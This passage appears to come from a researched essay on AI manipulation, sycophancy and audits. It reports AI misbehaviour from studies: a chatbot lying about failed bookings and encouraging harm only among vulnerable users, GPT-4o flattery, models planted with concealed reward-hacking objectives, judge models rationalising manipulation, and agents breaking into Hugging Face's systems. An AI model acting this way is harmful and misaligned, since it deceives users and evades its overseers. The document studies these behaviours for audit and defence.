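A system can also learn to steer users because steering raises its score. Suppose a video app recommends one kind of programme for ten rounds and earns points for how much the user watches. Option A, nature documentaries, earns 0.6 every round, for a total of 6.0. Option B, angry political clips, earns 0.4 in each of the first three rounds. By then the user has developed a taste for the clips, and they earn 0.9 in each of the remaining seven, for a total of 3 × 0.4 + 7 × 0.9 = 7.5.

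A system that maximises each round's points separately will choose A at the start, because it scores 0.6 rather than 0.4. One that maximises the total will learn to choose B, even if nobody told it to change anyone's taste. The two options tie at 3.0 points after five rounds, so changing the user's tastes raises the total only if the system plans more than five rounds ahead. Ten rounds of B would be worth only 4.0 by the user's original tastes. The app's score doesn't count this loss because it always measures the user's current tastes.

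*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) found the same pattern in a ten-round simulation. A recommender trained to maximise long-run engagement scored 7.49, compared with 5.71 for a short-sighted one. It did this by drawing simulated users towards tastes that made their choices more predictable. When the researchers rescored the recommendations by the users' original tastes, the long-run system got −0.08 and the short-sighted one 1.99.

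Carroll and colleagues weakened the incentive by training another long-run system with a penalty for moving users away from their original tastes, or from the way their tastes would have drifted under random recommendations. Its engagement fell to 5.28, but its score by users' original tastes rose to 6.21. The researchers chose a set-up in which the incentive to shift preferences would be visible, and they assumed a model of how users' tastes change. The simulation therefore shows that the problem is possible, but not how common it is on real platforms.

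### Two susceptible users in a hundred

Chatbots can learn to manipulate users from approval alone. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small chatbot on the reactions of users simulated by other language models. The chatbot had already had safety training and at first behaved well in most situations, but within a few rounds it had learned harmful behaviour. For example, when a flight-booking tool failed, the chatbot told users that the booking had succeeded, because they disliked hearing about errors.

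In therapy-like conversations, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use or violence among users who wanted encouragement. The researchers then made only 2% of the users susceptible, giving them backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to recognise these users and encouraged only them, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It scored no worse on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity than before this training.

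Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data only partly helped. The chatbot no longer learned to lie about bookings, but it learned to talk people out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is more subtle than a lie about a booking, which the traveller would discover by the time they got to the airport.

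Unlike the video app, this chatbot didn't need to plan ahead, because most of its training conversations had only one or two replies and pleasing the user immediately was enough. Longer conversations of up to ten turns made the training unstable and did not noticeably increase the harm.

No real person took part, so the results depend on whether some real users would approve of such replies. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) also used simulated people and found a similar trade-off in advertising. Training models to win over customers raised sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

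### Hearts and thumbs-up from real users

Companies have trained chatbots on real users' approval too. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used the heart emoji that people can attach to its chatbot's replies. Only about one message in a thousand received a heart. Meta chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week later. It trained a model to predict which replies would receive a heart, then used those predictions as part of the reward when training the chatbot.

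In a live test, the chatbot version trained with the most weight on hearts from users received 28% more of them than the version trained without this reward. Its tone became bubblier, and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. People often gave hearts when saying goodbye, and with too much of this training the chatbot began adding lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" These lines are easy to notice and not dangerous, but they show that a chatbot can learn to win real users' approval without becoming more useful.

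OpenAI had a more serious failure in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, made it more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with or flatter users even when they were wrong. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI believes several changes together caused the problem, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

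Users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the update. OpenAI began a full rollback within four days.

Training on approval is probably not the only cause of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped an answer because the user objected, but every version with further training did so. That further training usually starts with example answers for the model to imitate, so some of the sycophancy may come from the examples.

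### Why users rate agreement highly

Sycophancy makes people surer of what they already think, rather than pushing them towards a company's product or a model's opinion. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 widely used models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models told them they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

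The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. On seven-point scales, those with the sycophantic chatbot were about one point more convinced afterward that they had been right and half a point less willing to make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated its replies higher. The researchers had told this chatbot to be sycophantic, but it endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models did.

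Users may well notice that a chatbot is being nice, but what it leaves out is harder to notice. The sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or their point of view, which is selective framing by omission. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) also describes research in which people rated sycophantic models as less biased than others. Users asked to judge chatbots for bias could therefore rate the most flattering one as the fairest.

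In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to analyse 1.5 million real conversations with Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential to distort people's beliefs, values or actions received more thumbs-up than average.

Approval was also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average when they had acted on the chatbot's advice or sent a message it wrote, often because they said they regretted it. Users thus seem to give lower ratings when they notice harm and higher ratings when they don't. However, people choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply. In a test with invented conversations, a model that Anthropic had trained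 to score Claude's answers neither clearly favoured nor discouraged replies that risked such harm, so users' approval doesn't automatically shape a chatbot's behaviour.

### Whether unintended steering is manipulation

Definitions of manipulation that require intent would exclude most of these cases, unless a system's behaviour can stand in for intent. If intent isn't required, some of them clearly qualify. The therapy chatbot is the clearest example, because it identified the users who were easiest to exploit and treated only them badly. The booking chatbot's behaviour even looks purposeful, because when the filter blocked lies, further training produced a different way to avoid disappointing the user. But the search for a tactic that worked happened during training, and not necessarily inside the finished model.

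Sonnet's advice about repositories is a milder case. Sonnet steered the user toward a single repository without saying so, but it gave real reasons that a programmer could check. The advice is suspect because the user had asked for help thinking and could reasonably assume that Sonnet would challenge both options equally. If Sonnet had first said that it favoured a single repository, the same arguments would have been ordinary persuasion.

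Sycophancy is harder to classify because agreeing with the user is often right. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats it as one result of a useful ability to revise answers when the conversation supplies new information. This ability produces sycophancy when a model gives a user's unsupported claim too much weight, but suppressing it could make the model worse at taking in good evidence. A chatbot should back down when a user points out a real error, but if it tells both sides of a quarrel that they behaved well, it is exploiting their wish to be right.

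In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some ChatGPT users describe its sycophancy as a side effect of training, while others think OpenAI chose it to keep people using the product. OpenAI didn't set out to make GPT-4o flatter people, but it had discussed the risk of sycophancy before the update and released the update partly because users liked it. The harm was therefore foreseeable enough to raise the question of responsibility, even without intent. It is even more foreseeable for a company that rewards a chatbot for thumbs-up ratings today.

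## What audits can detect

A chatbot may steer people even if its developer never told it to. The developer may not know this is happening, and users see too few conversations to tell. An audit, which is a systematic test by someone other than the system's ordinary users, might detect this.

A consumer group auditing a shop's chatbot could ask whether a reply manipulated a customer, whether the chatbot favours some products across thousands of replies, or whether customers came to believe something they otherwise wouldn't have. A chatbot can favour one brand through replies that each look fair, and it can do so without changing anyone's mind, so answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others.

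### Ten kinds of hidden intention

The cheapest way to check large numbers of replies is to have another language model read them. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) tested how well this works for ten kinds of covert steering, which it calls hidden intentions. They include secret product promotion, slanted political framing, appeals to fear or guilt, false claims of expertise, and invented consensus ("most people think..."). Two others, needless refusals and insecure code, can harm users but don't fit most definitions of manipulation well.

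The researchers had two small models answer 4,000 prompts and made them display a hidden intention in half of their answers. Other models then judged each answer. Some judges read a description of the one intention to look for, some read descriptions of all ten, and some received only a general request to look for manipulation. In the table, the first figure is the share of manipulative answers the judge missed, and the second is its false positive rate, the share of harmless answers it wrongly flagged.

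| Judge | Told which kind to look for | Given all ten descriptions | Given no description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12% / 10% | 9% / 29% | 20% / 19% |
| o3 | 22% / 10% | 33% / 13% | 52% / 3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18% / 11% | 18% / 21% | 27% / 10% |

Auditors of a real system rarely know in advance what they are looking for, so the last column is the most realistic. In that column, o3 missed more than half of the manipulative replies, even though it reasons before it answers. The researchers could read the reasoning of a different judge and found that it often rationalized manipulation as harmless. GPT-5.4, the newest of the three, wrongly flagged fewer replies than GPT-4.1 but missed more. Claude Opus 4 missed only 2% of the manipulative replies but flagged 66% of the harmless ones. Much of the difference between judges seems to lie in how readily they flag a reply.

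Some judgments counted as false alarms may have been correct, because the researchers gave each reply only one label and a judge could have spotted a second kind of manipulation. The test was easy in most other ways, since the manipulation was blatant and fit into a single reply, whereas a real chatbot could spread it over a long conversation.

People also find it hard to identify manipulative tactics. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026), two trained annotators named the tactic in each of 98 chatbot messages and agreed only 55% of the time.

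### Why most alarms would be false

A false positive rate of 10% did little damage in this test because half of the replies were manipulative. In ordinary use, the prevalence of manipulation, meaning its share of all replies, is probably much lower. The auditor then needs to know the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged replies that really are manipulative:

precision = (catch rate × prevalence) ÷ (catch rate × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

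Suppose 1% of 10,000 replies are manipulative. A judge with a 12% miss rate and a 10% false positive rate would flag 88 of the 100 manipulative replies and 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only about 8% of its 1,078 flags would be correct. If half of the replies were manipulative, about 90% of its flags would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct at 1% prevalence, the judge would need a false positive rate below 0.9%.

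An auditor who reads only the flagged replies will still find manipulation about eight times as often as one who reads replies at random. But reading all 1,078 at two minutes each would take 36 hours, and the auditor would miss 12 of the 100 manipulative replies. If o3 did the same job without a description, about 14% of its flags would be right, but it would miss 52 of the 100.

Some kinds of slant may be much rarer than 1%. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) estimates from a sample of real conversations that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies show signs of political bias. At that rate, 10,000 replies would contain at most one biased reply on average, and a judge with a 10% false positive rate would flag about 1,000 unbiased ones.

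OpenAI's own automated grader must raise far fewer false alarms than that on ordinary conversations, or its estimate would have been much higher. Most requests have nothing to do with politics, which probably helps. A low count could also mean that the grader missed many biased replies, and outsiders can't check because they don't have the conversations. Even a rate of 0.01% would mean 100,000 biased replies per billion.

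### The same request from both sides

An auditor can check whether a system favours one side on average by comparing its replies instead of judging each one alone. The usual method is paired prompts, two requests that differ only in the side they favour.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. A model does badly on the main measure, even-handedness, if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side's position and a few bullet points for the other's. Four models from three companies scored between 94% and 97%, GPT-5 scored 89%, and Llama 4 scored 66%. Anthropic used one of its own models as the grader, which is a conflict of interest, but GPT-5 agreed with that model's judgements of even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement among human graders in a similar exercise.

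*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim et al., 2026) uses pairs of subjects such as socialism and capitalism. When asked to criticise Christianity, GPT-5.5 listed ten kinds of harm, from cover-ups of abuse to political authoritarianism. When asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack", offered criticism of particular laws and movements, and stressed how diverse Muslims are. Someone who read only one of these replies could find it reasonable, because the uneven treatment appears only when the two are compared.

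GPT-5.5 scored 38% on Phan and colleagues' measure of consistent tone and framing, and the best commercial model they tested scored 47%. Anthropic's scores look very different, but the two teams tested different models and measured different things. Anthropic's main measure compares how fully a model helps each side, while the judge used by Phan and colleagues checks for 38 rhetorical techniques, such as attaching caveats to only one side. Anthropic says there is no agreed definition of political bias, and that a model is less likely to count as even-handed when a test compares more features.

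The choice of pairs is also open to dispute. Phan and colleagues match Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan, but the two presidents did different things, so fair criticism of them would differ too. Uneven treatment of a single pair is therefore weak evidence of bias, but gentler treatment of one side across dozens of pairs is stronger evidence.

A model can pass a paired test and still steer people, because the test covers only the kind of request it contains. Pradhan and colleagues tested six models, and all of them passed a paired test, but several steered users who wanted advice. Existing tests also can't distinguish a model that sets its position aside from one that has no position, because they don't first establish which side the model favours.

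Paired tests can also reveal a commercial bias. In *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026), a language model ranked product pages. When the researchers replaced a real brand name with an invented one and changed nothing else, the page ranked lower. Rewriting the page in a style meant to appeal to AI search did not close the gap. This shows that the name affected the ranking, but not that anyone paid for a higher rank. A shopper might also reasonably prefer a familiar brand.

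### How many sessions an auditor needs

A chatbot can answer the same question differently when asked again. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search summaries 117 real shopping questions, three times each. For 27% to 40% of the questions, depending on the system, the three replies differed in whether they called any product the best. A single screenshot of a suspicious recommendation is therefore weak evidence of bias.

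The researchers also sent the questions to the interfaces that OpenAI and Google provide for software developers, which many auditors use because they are easier to automate. The websites that ChatGPT cited on its public page and through the developer interface overlapped by only 12% on average, and those that Gemini cited overlapped by 15%. Some of the difference may be ordinary variation between replies, but an auditor who tests only the developer version can't assume that consumers see the same thing.

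The number of sessions an auditor needs depends mostly on the size of the lean. In the eBook experiment, 22.4% of people chose a sponsored book on the search page and 61.2% did with the persuasive chatbot. A standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each group to tell two such rates apart:

people per group ≈ 15.7 × variance ÷ difference²

The variance describes how much individual outcomes differ. For a yes-or-no choice, it is the share who say yes multiplied by the share who say no. The two rates average 41.8%, so the variance is about 0.418 × 0.582 = 0.243. The rates differ by 0.388, and the square of that is 0.151. The formula gives 15.7 × 0.243 ÷ 0.151, or about 25 people per group.

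The 15.7 comes from two conventions. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference in either direction when there is none, and they want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). To meet both conventions, the real difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, where a standard error is the typical amount by which chance throws off an estimate. Squaring 2.8 gives about 7.85. Because chance affects both groups, this is doubled to 15.7.

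Audits need far more people to detect smaller effects. An audit would need about 100 people per group to distinguish the subtle chatbot, which led 40.7% to choose a sponsored book, from the search page. It would need about 1,500 per group for the chatbot that only listed sponsored books first, where the figure was 26.8%. An auditor of a real shop would also have to find out which products the shop is promoting.

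### Whether anyone changed their mind

Even if a chatbot's replies clearly favor one side, they may not influence anyone. Shen and colleagues found that auditors can't estimate this influence by counting manipulative tactics in transcripts. They had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain discuss an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, with GPT-4o. In some groups, the chatbot had a hidden aim. People rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and their ratings moved up or down by an average of 15.7 points.

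The researchers then applied detection methods from earlier studies to the transcripts and checked how closely each method's scores correlated with the size of the belief change, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. Every measure of particular tactics or of honesty and fairness had a correlation within 0.05 of zero. Only a general rating of how persuasive the chatbot was did better, at only 0.14. This fits the earlier result from Akbulut and colleagues.

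Language models did better when Shen and colleagues asked them to predict each person's final rating directly. The correlations between their predictions and the actual change ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. The best model, GPT-4o, was off by 14.3 points on average, only slightly better than the 15.7 points from always predicting no change.

The tactics may still have worked, since people whose chatbot had a harmful aim had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief. The correlations could have hidden such an effect because they counted changes in either direction and included ordinary conversations, which also change people's minds. Still, to find out whether beliefs changed, an auditor has to ask people what they believe and compare groups.

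Detecting a small effect takes a large number of people. In the eight-week field experiment, the covert chatbot shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. The variance is 1 in these units, so the same formula gives 15.7 ÷ 0.034², or about 13,600 people per group. An effect half as large would need four times as many.

Researchers can reduce this number by asking people's opinions beforehand and adjusting for them, because much of the variation in final answers comes from initial differences. The adjustment multiplies the number needed by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between first and last answers. With a correlation of 0.8, about 4,900 people per group would be enough. Without the adjustment, a study the size of the field experiment's final survey, which had 2,566 people in total, would usually miss an effect this small.

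A company with millions of users could easily run such a test by randomly assigning users to two versions of its chatbot. Outsiders have to recruit participants and often build their own chatbot, in which case they learn what a covert instruction could do but not what a particular company's product is doing.

### From replies to contracts

What an auditor can learn also depends on their access to the system. With black-box access, the auditor can send requests and read the replies. White-box access adds the model's internals, which are the numbers it learned in training and the activity they produce when it answers. Grey-box access falls between the two, though definitions vary. Much of the evidence about manipulation lies outside the model.

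| Evidence | What an auditor can learn from it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to test requests | Whether the system leans on those requests | Why it leans, and how often real users meet the lean |
| Logs of real use | Who received slanted replies, and how many | Whether the replies changed anyone's mind |
| Hidden instructions | Whether someone told the system to promote a product or view | Whether it also has leanings from training |
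| Training data and rewards | Whether training encouraged the behaviour | Whether the finished system behaves that way |
| Model internals | Whether the model favours a side that its reply leaves out | Whether anyone intended this |
| Contracts and emails | Who paid, and what they wanted | Whether they got it |

Outsiders usually have only the first of these. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside evaluators rarely, if ever, receive training data or model internals. A business that builds its chatbot on another company's model can see more. It has the logs, the instructions and the documents its chatbot looks up, but not the training data, according to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026). None of this would have been enough to expose Purdue's payment for the opioid alert, which investigators found in contracts and emails.

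Deeper access to a model helps auditors more with some questions than with others. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained automated auditors with different amounts of access, data and compute. One task was to measure the average gap between a model's predictions for two groups of people. The predictions alone were nearly enough for this, and more test cases helped more than access to the model's internals. Measuring how far a chatbot leans to one side on average is a similar task, so outside auditors should be able to do it if they can ask the chatbot enough questions.

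Internals were more useful for detecting lies by language models. Goyal and colleagues scored their detectors on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector trained on 3,000 conversations without internals scored 0.90, while one trained on 100 conversations with a single layer of internal activity scored 0.92. However, the models had told these lies on instruction. With full access and all the data, the average score fell from 0.99 on such lies to 0.67 on kinds that were absent from the detector's training data. An auditor looking for a new form of manipulation could therefore be falsely reassured by a detector that did well on familiar ones.

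Black-box auditors also have to trust that the answers they receive are genuine. In another experiment, a dishonest developer reported the model's answer to a different input. Detectors given only the answer did no better than chance, but they improved with access to more of the model's internals. The models were tiny classifiers, so the size of the improvement may differ for chatbots.

Auditors' access can be limited even after a serious incident. Goyal and colleagues describe the outside investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers had six days to answer seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

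### Searching for a planted objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested the value of access by training a model to pursue and conceal an objective, then having four teams look for it. The objective was reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. Goyal and colleagues attribute the successes to access to the model's internals and training data, and note that the team that could only send the model requests failed. Because only one team had such limited access, its failure could also reflect its skill or luck.

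Sheshadri and colleagues tested the same idea on a larger scale, with an AI investigator in place of human teams. They trained 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and a reluctance to admit it. Some flattered users, some tried to make them emotionally attached, and some subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. The investigator made ten guesses after each investigation, and the researchers counted the investigation as successful if any guess was right.

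The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with an ordinary chat window and 58% with the best tool, which had another model write many different openings for the target to continue as plain text, without the usual chat format. Tools that read the target's internals helped with some targets but did worse overall than the best prompting tools. On the models hardest to audit, the average success rate across all tools was 22%.

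These results are consistent with the earlier exercise, because none of the tools let the investigator search the training data. They suggest that examining a model's internals is of limited use to an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. In one case, a tool picked up signs related to the hidden behaviour, cheating on programming tests, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a stronger one might have followed the clue. On the other hand, behaviours that researchers plant through narrow training may be easier to find than those that develop by accident.

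### Different answers for different people

In one planted behaviour, the model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic, and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this by chatting with the model, and tools that read the model's internals didn't help. It succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two versions of the model once it had a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model then invented users who worked at Anthropic, so the investigator knew what to test. Customers usually can't make a model write the user's side in a company's chat window.

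Selective behaviour like this is hard for auditors to detect. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users encouraged harm only among the susceptible 2%. An auditor would need about 150 randomly chosen test users to have a 95% chance of including at least one susceptible user. For behaviour that affects one conversation in 10,000, the auditor would need about 30,000 conversations and would still have to recognise the case. Random testing is very unlikely to find behaviour triggered by a particular phrase that nobody would type by chance. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) also describes black-box testing as unreliable for finding such backdoors.

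When a system personalizes what it shows, an average across users can also hide a slant in what some of them see. For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days after the 2024 US election. A language model controlled each account, choosing what to like and whom to follow according to one of 14 invented personalities. Accounts with the same personality behaved by the same rules, but some showed X a different age, gender or location.

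Averaged over all the personalities, these details made almost no difference to what X displayed. They sometimes made a difference within particular personalities, and the same change could increase a kind of content for one and reduce it for another. An auditor who looked only at the average would have concluded that the details had no effect. But there were only about twice as many significant results for single personalities as chance would produce, so about half of them could be flukes. An auditor who examines more groups will get more false alarms, and each group needs enough accounts of its own.

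Auditors also lack an agreed standard for neutral behaviour. The eBook experiment had a neutral baseline of 20%, the rate expected by chance, but nobody can say how often an unbiased chatbot should recommend a Samsung phone. An auditor can more easily show that a chatbot's recommendations changed after an advertising deal, or that they differ between customers with the same needs.

Even a plain political question may not be neutral. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models standard political questionnaires. On 500 questions that divide Americans by party, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers 70–77% of the time. This fell to 14–43% when the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican and rose to 85–93% when the person claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

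When asked to describe the person behind a question with no introduction, the models nearly always named a researcher, pollster or academic. They also predicted, 75% of the time, that this person would want the answer Democrats prefer. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the usual tests partly measure how a model adapts to its guess about who is asking. However, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" could also be read as a request to answer as a conservative would, which might account for some of the shift in answers.

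A single score for political bias measures how a model answers someone who appears to be a researcher. The same chatbot might flatter a conservative user rather than show a liberal slant. To detect this, auditors would have to ask the same questions as many different types of user would, and report the results for each type separately.

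## Whether warnings and disclosure protect people

If an audit finds that a pharmacy's chatbot favours certain brands, the simplest remedy is to tell customers. Disclosure means telling people that a system is an AI, is sponsored, is biased or may be wrong. It costs a company little and leaves customers free to choose, but customers must then mostly protect themselves from the system's influence.

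If the pharmacy puts the line "Some manufacturers pay us" above the chat, the notice can fail at any of several points. A customer with a headache has to notice the line, understand it, and realise that it applies to her and to the tablets on her screen. To judge how far to discount the chatbot's praise, she has to know which brand the payments favour and roughly how strongly. She then has to make that correction, and she usually needs another source of information to find a better product.

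### Understanding a notice and taking it personally

Many readers in the eBook experiment seem to have seen a "Sponsored" label without connecting it to the chatbot's sales talk. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in a small experiment with a virtual-reality headset. Each of 24 people had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against one of their opinions. In two of them, the chatbot received the person's heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state of mind and adapt its tone.

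Participants learned about this only halfway through. Until then, they rated the adaptive chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive than the ordinary one on a seven-point scale. Afterwards, their ratings fell and the gap shrank to 0.33 points, but their opinions still moved towards the chatbot's side about as far as before. One participant knew about the sensors but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". The disclosure always came at the same point, so tiredness or practice could explain the lower ratings, and with only 24 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect on opinions. Still, the result is a reason not to treat lower persuasiveness ratings as proof that people resisted a chatbot.

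People may also understand a warning but think it applies only to others. In a 2001 survey by Michael Steinman and colleagues, 61% of 105 American medical residents said that drug companies' marketing did not influence their own prescribing. Only 16% thought other doctors were equally unaffected. If a doctor who thinks this way learns that a sponsor paid for an alert, she may expect it to mislead her colleagues but read it no more carefully herself. The survey measured only what residents believed, so it doesn't show whose prescribing the marketing changed.

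### What "written by AI" tells a reader

Readers can learn from a label that an AI wrote a text, but not which way the text leans. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. They told some readers that an AI had written the text, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The arguments moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. The labels made no significant difference, even though more than nine in ten people believed them. Wei and colleagues cite a similar finding from social media, where labels on AI-made posts changed people's beliefs about AI's role but had little effect on whether they engaged with the posts.

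This isn't necessarily irrational, because an argument can be sound whoever wrote it. The label helps someone who wants to know whether she is talking to a person, but it gives her no reason to suspect that the text leaves something out.

People who know which way they are being influenced may still go along with it. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, George Loewenstein, Cindy Bryce and colleagues (2015) asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document that says which treatments they would want if they became too ill to speak for themselves. The researchers told some people about the form's default answers before they began and others after they had finished, then let them revise their choices. The defaults still influenced those choices. Nobody's real care depended on the form, and some people may have had no firm preference to return to. Even so, the result suggests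 that a company that profits from a default may not need to hide it.

### Guessing the value of a jar of coins

Correcting for a bias also requires some idea of its size. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested how well people do this when they know an adviser gains from misleading them. The experiment, which Cain's dissertation describes in detail, divided 147 students into advisers and guessers. Advisers could examine six jars of coins closely. Guessers saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and read an adviser's suggestion.

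Guessers earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, but others earned more when it was high, which gave them a conflict of interest. In one of the two versions with this conflict, the guesser read about it in large bold type under the advice.

| | Adviser gains from accurate guesses | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
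|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice minus the adviser's own private estimate | under $1 | $3.32 | over $7 |

Guessers estimated how much money was in jars that held $18.16 on average. Disclosing the advisers' conflict of interest raised the amounts they suggested by $4, but guessers increased their discount of that advice by less than $2.50. Guessers who were told about the conflict made larger errors than those who knew nothing about it, and tended to earn less.

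Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerate to compensate because they expect listeners to discount their advice, and that they feel freer to mislead someone who has had fair warning. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reviews later experiments, which support the second explanation more clearly. People judged misleading advice to be less unethical if it came with a disclosure. Expecting a discount had mixed effects, because some advisers toned down their advice for fear that obvious exaggeration would put listeners off.

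The finding about advisers has held up better than the one about listeners. Sunita Sah repeated a later version of the experiment in 2019, according to *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications. Advisers again gave more biased advice after disclosing their conflict of interest, but Sah found little or no effect on the people they advised.

Disclosure might relieve the guilt of the people who write a chatbot's instructions, though the chatbot itself has none. A company could also decide that a label entitles it to push users harder.

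### Advice that people distrust and follow

Disclosing a conflict of interest can also pressure people to follow the advice. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between two rolls of a die for prizes. Roll A was worth more than twice as much as roll B, but some advisers won a prize only if the other person chose B. When these advisers recommended B, 52% of people chose it if they didn't know about the conflict, and 81% chose it if the adviser had disclosed the conflict. Those who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less but felt awkward refusing it, because that would suggest they thought the adviser was corrupt.

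Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The burden of disclosure*, report six experiments on this pressure, which eased when someone other than the adviser revealed the conflict, when people chose in private, and when they had time to think. Chatbot users already have most of these advantages, because they can close the window without offending anyone, unlike a patient whose doctor mentions a consulting fee. Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021), in *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*, concluded from a field experiment that such disclosures are no panacea if the aim is for patients to allow for a doctor's possible bias.

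In another experiment in the 2011 review, people took advice from a single adviser with a conflict of interest almost at face value, whether or not they knew about the conflict. They gave it less weight when they also heard from an adviser without a conflict, a comparison that a shopper who asks one chatbot for one recommendation doesn't have. The second adviser helped only when people knew which adviser had the conflict, the bias was obvious, and they received both pieces of advice together.

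Some experiments have found that disclosure makes advisers more honest, for instance when they can build a reputation or when listeners can punish them. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that these experiments made lies unrealistically easy to identify. A doctor who takes fees from an opioid maker probably believes that the drug helps her patients, and nobody can point to one prescription as a lie. Cain is defending his own earlier findings, but the objection applies well to chatbots because selective framing contains no false statement for a customer to catch and punish.

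### Four sentences before the chat

Recent experiments with AI are more encouraging. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a four-sentence warning on 3,208 Americans in two experiments. The warning said that language models make honest mistakes but can also have other motives, that they may emphasise one side of an issue, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. Participants then talked with a chatbot instructed to change their minds about housing policy or one of 15 other political questions.

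Across the experiments, people who saw no warning moved an average of 8.4 points towards the chatbot's side on a 100-point scale. The warning reduced this movement by 48% (plausible range 37% to 60%). When the researchers pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the reduction was about 2 points. People's trust in AI in general did not measurably fall.

The warning may have removed more than half of the real persuasion, because some of the 8.4 points could be drift that no warning would prevent. People who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again. The chatbot usually argued against a person's first answer, so this drift could look like persuasion.

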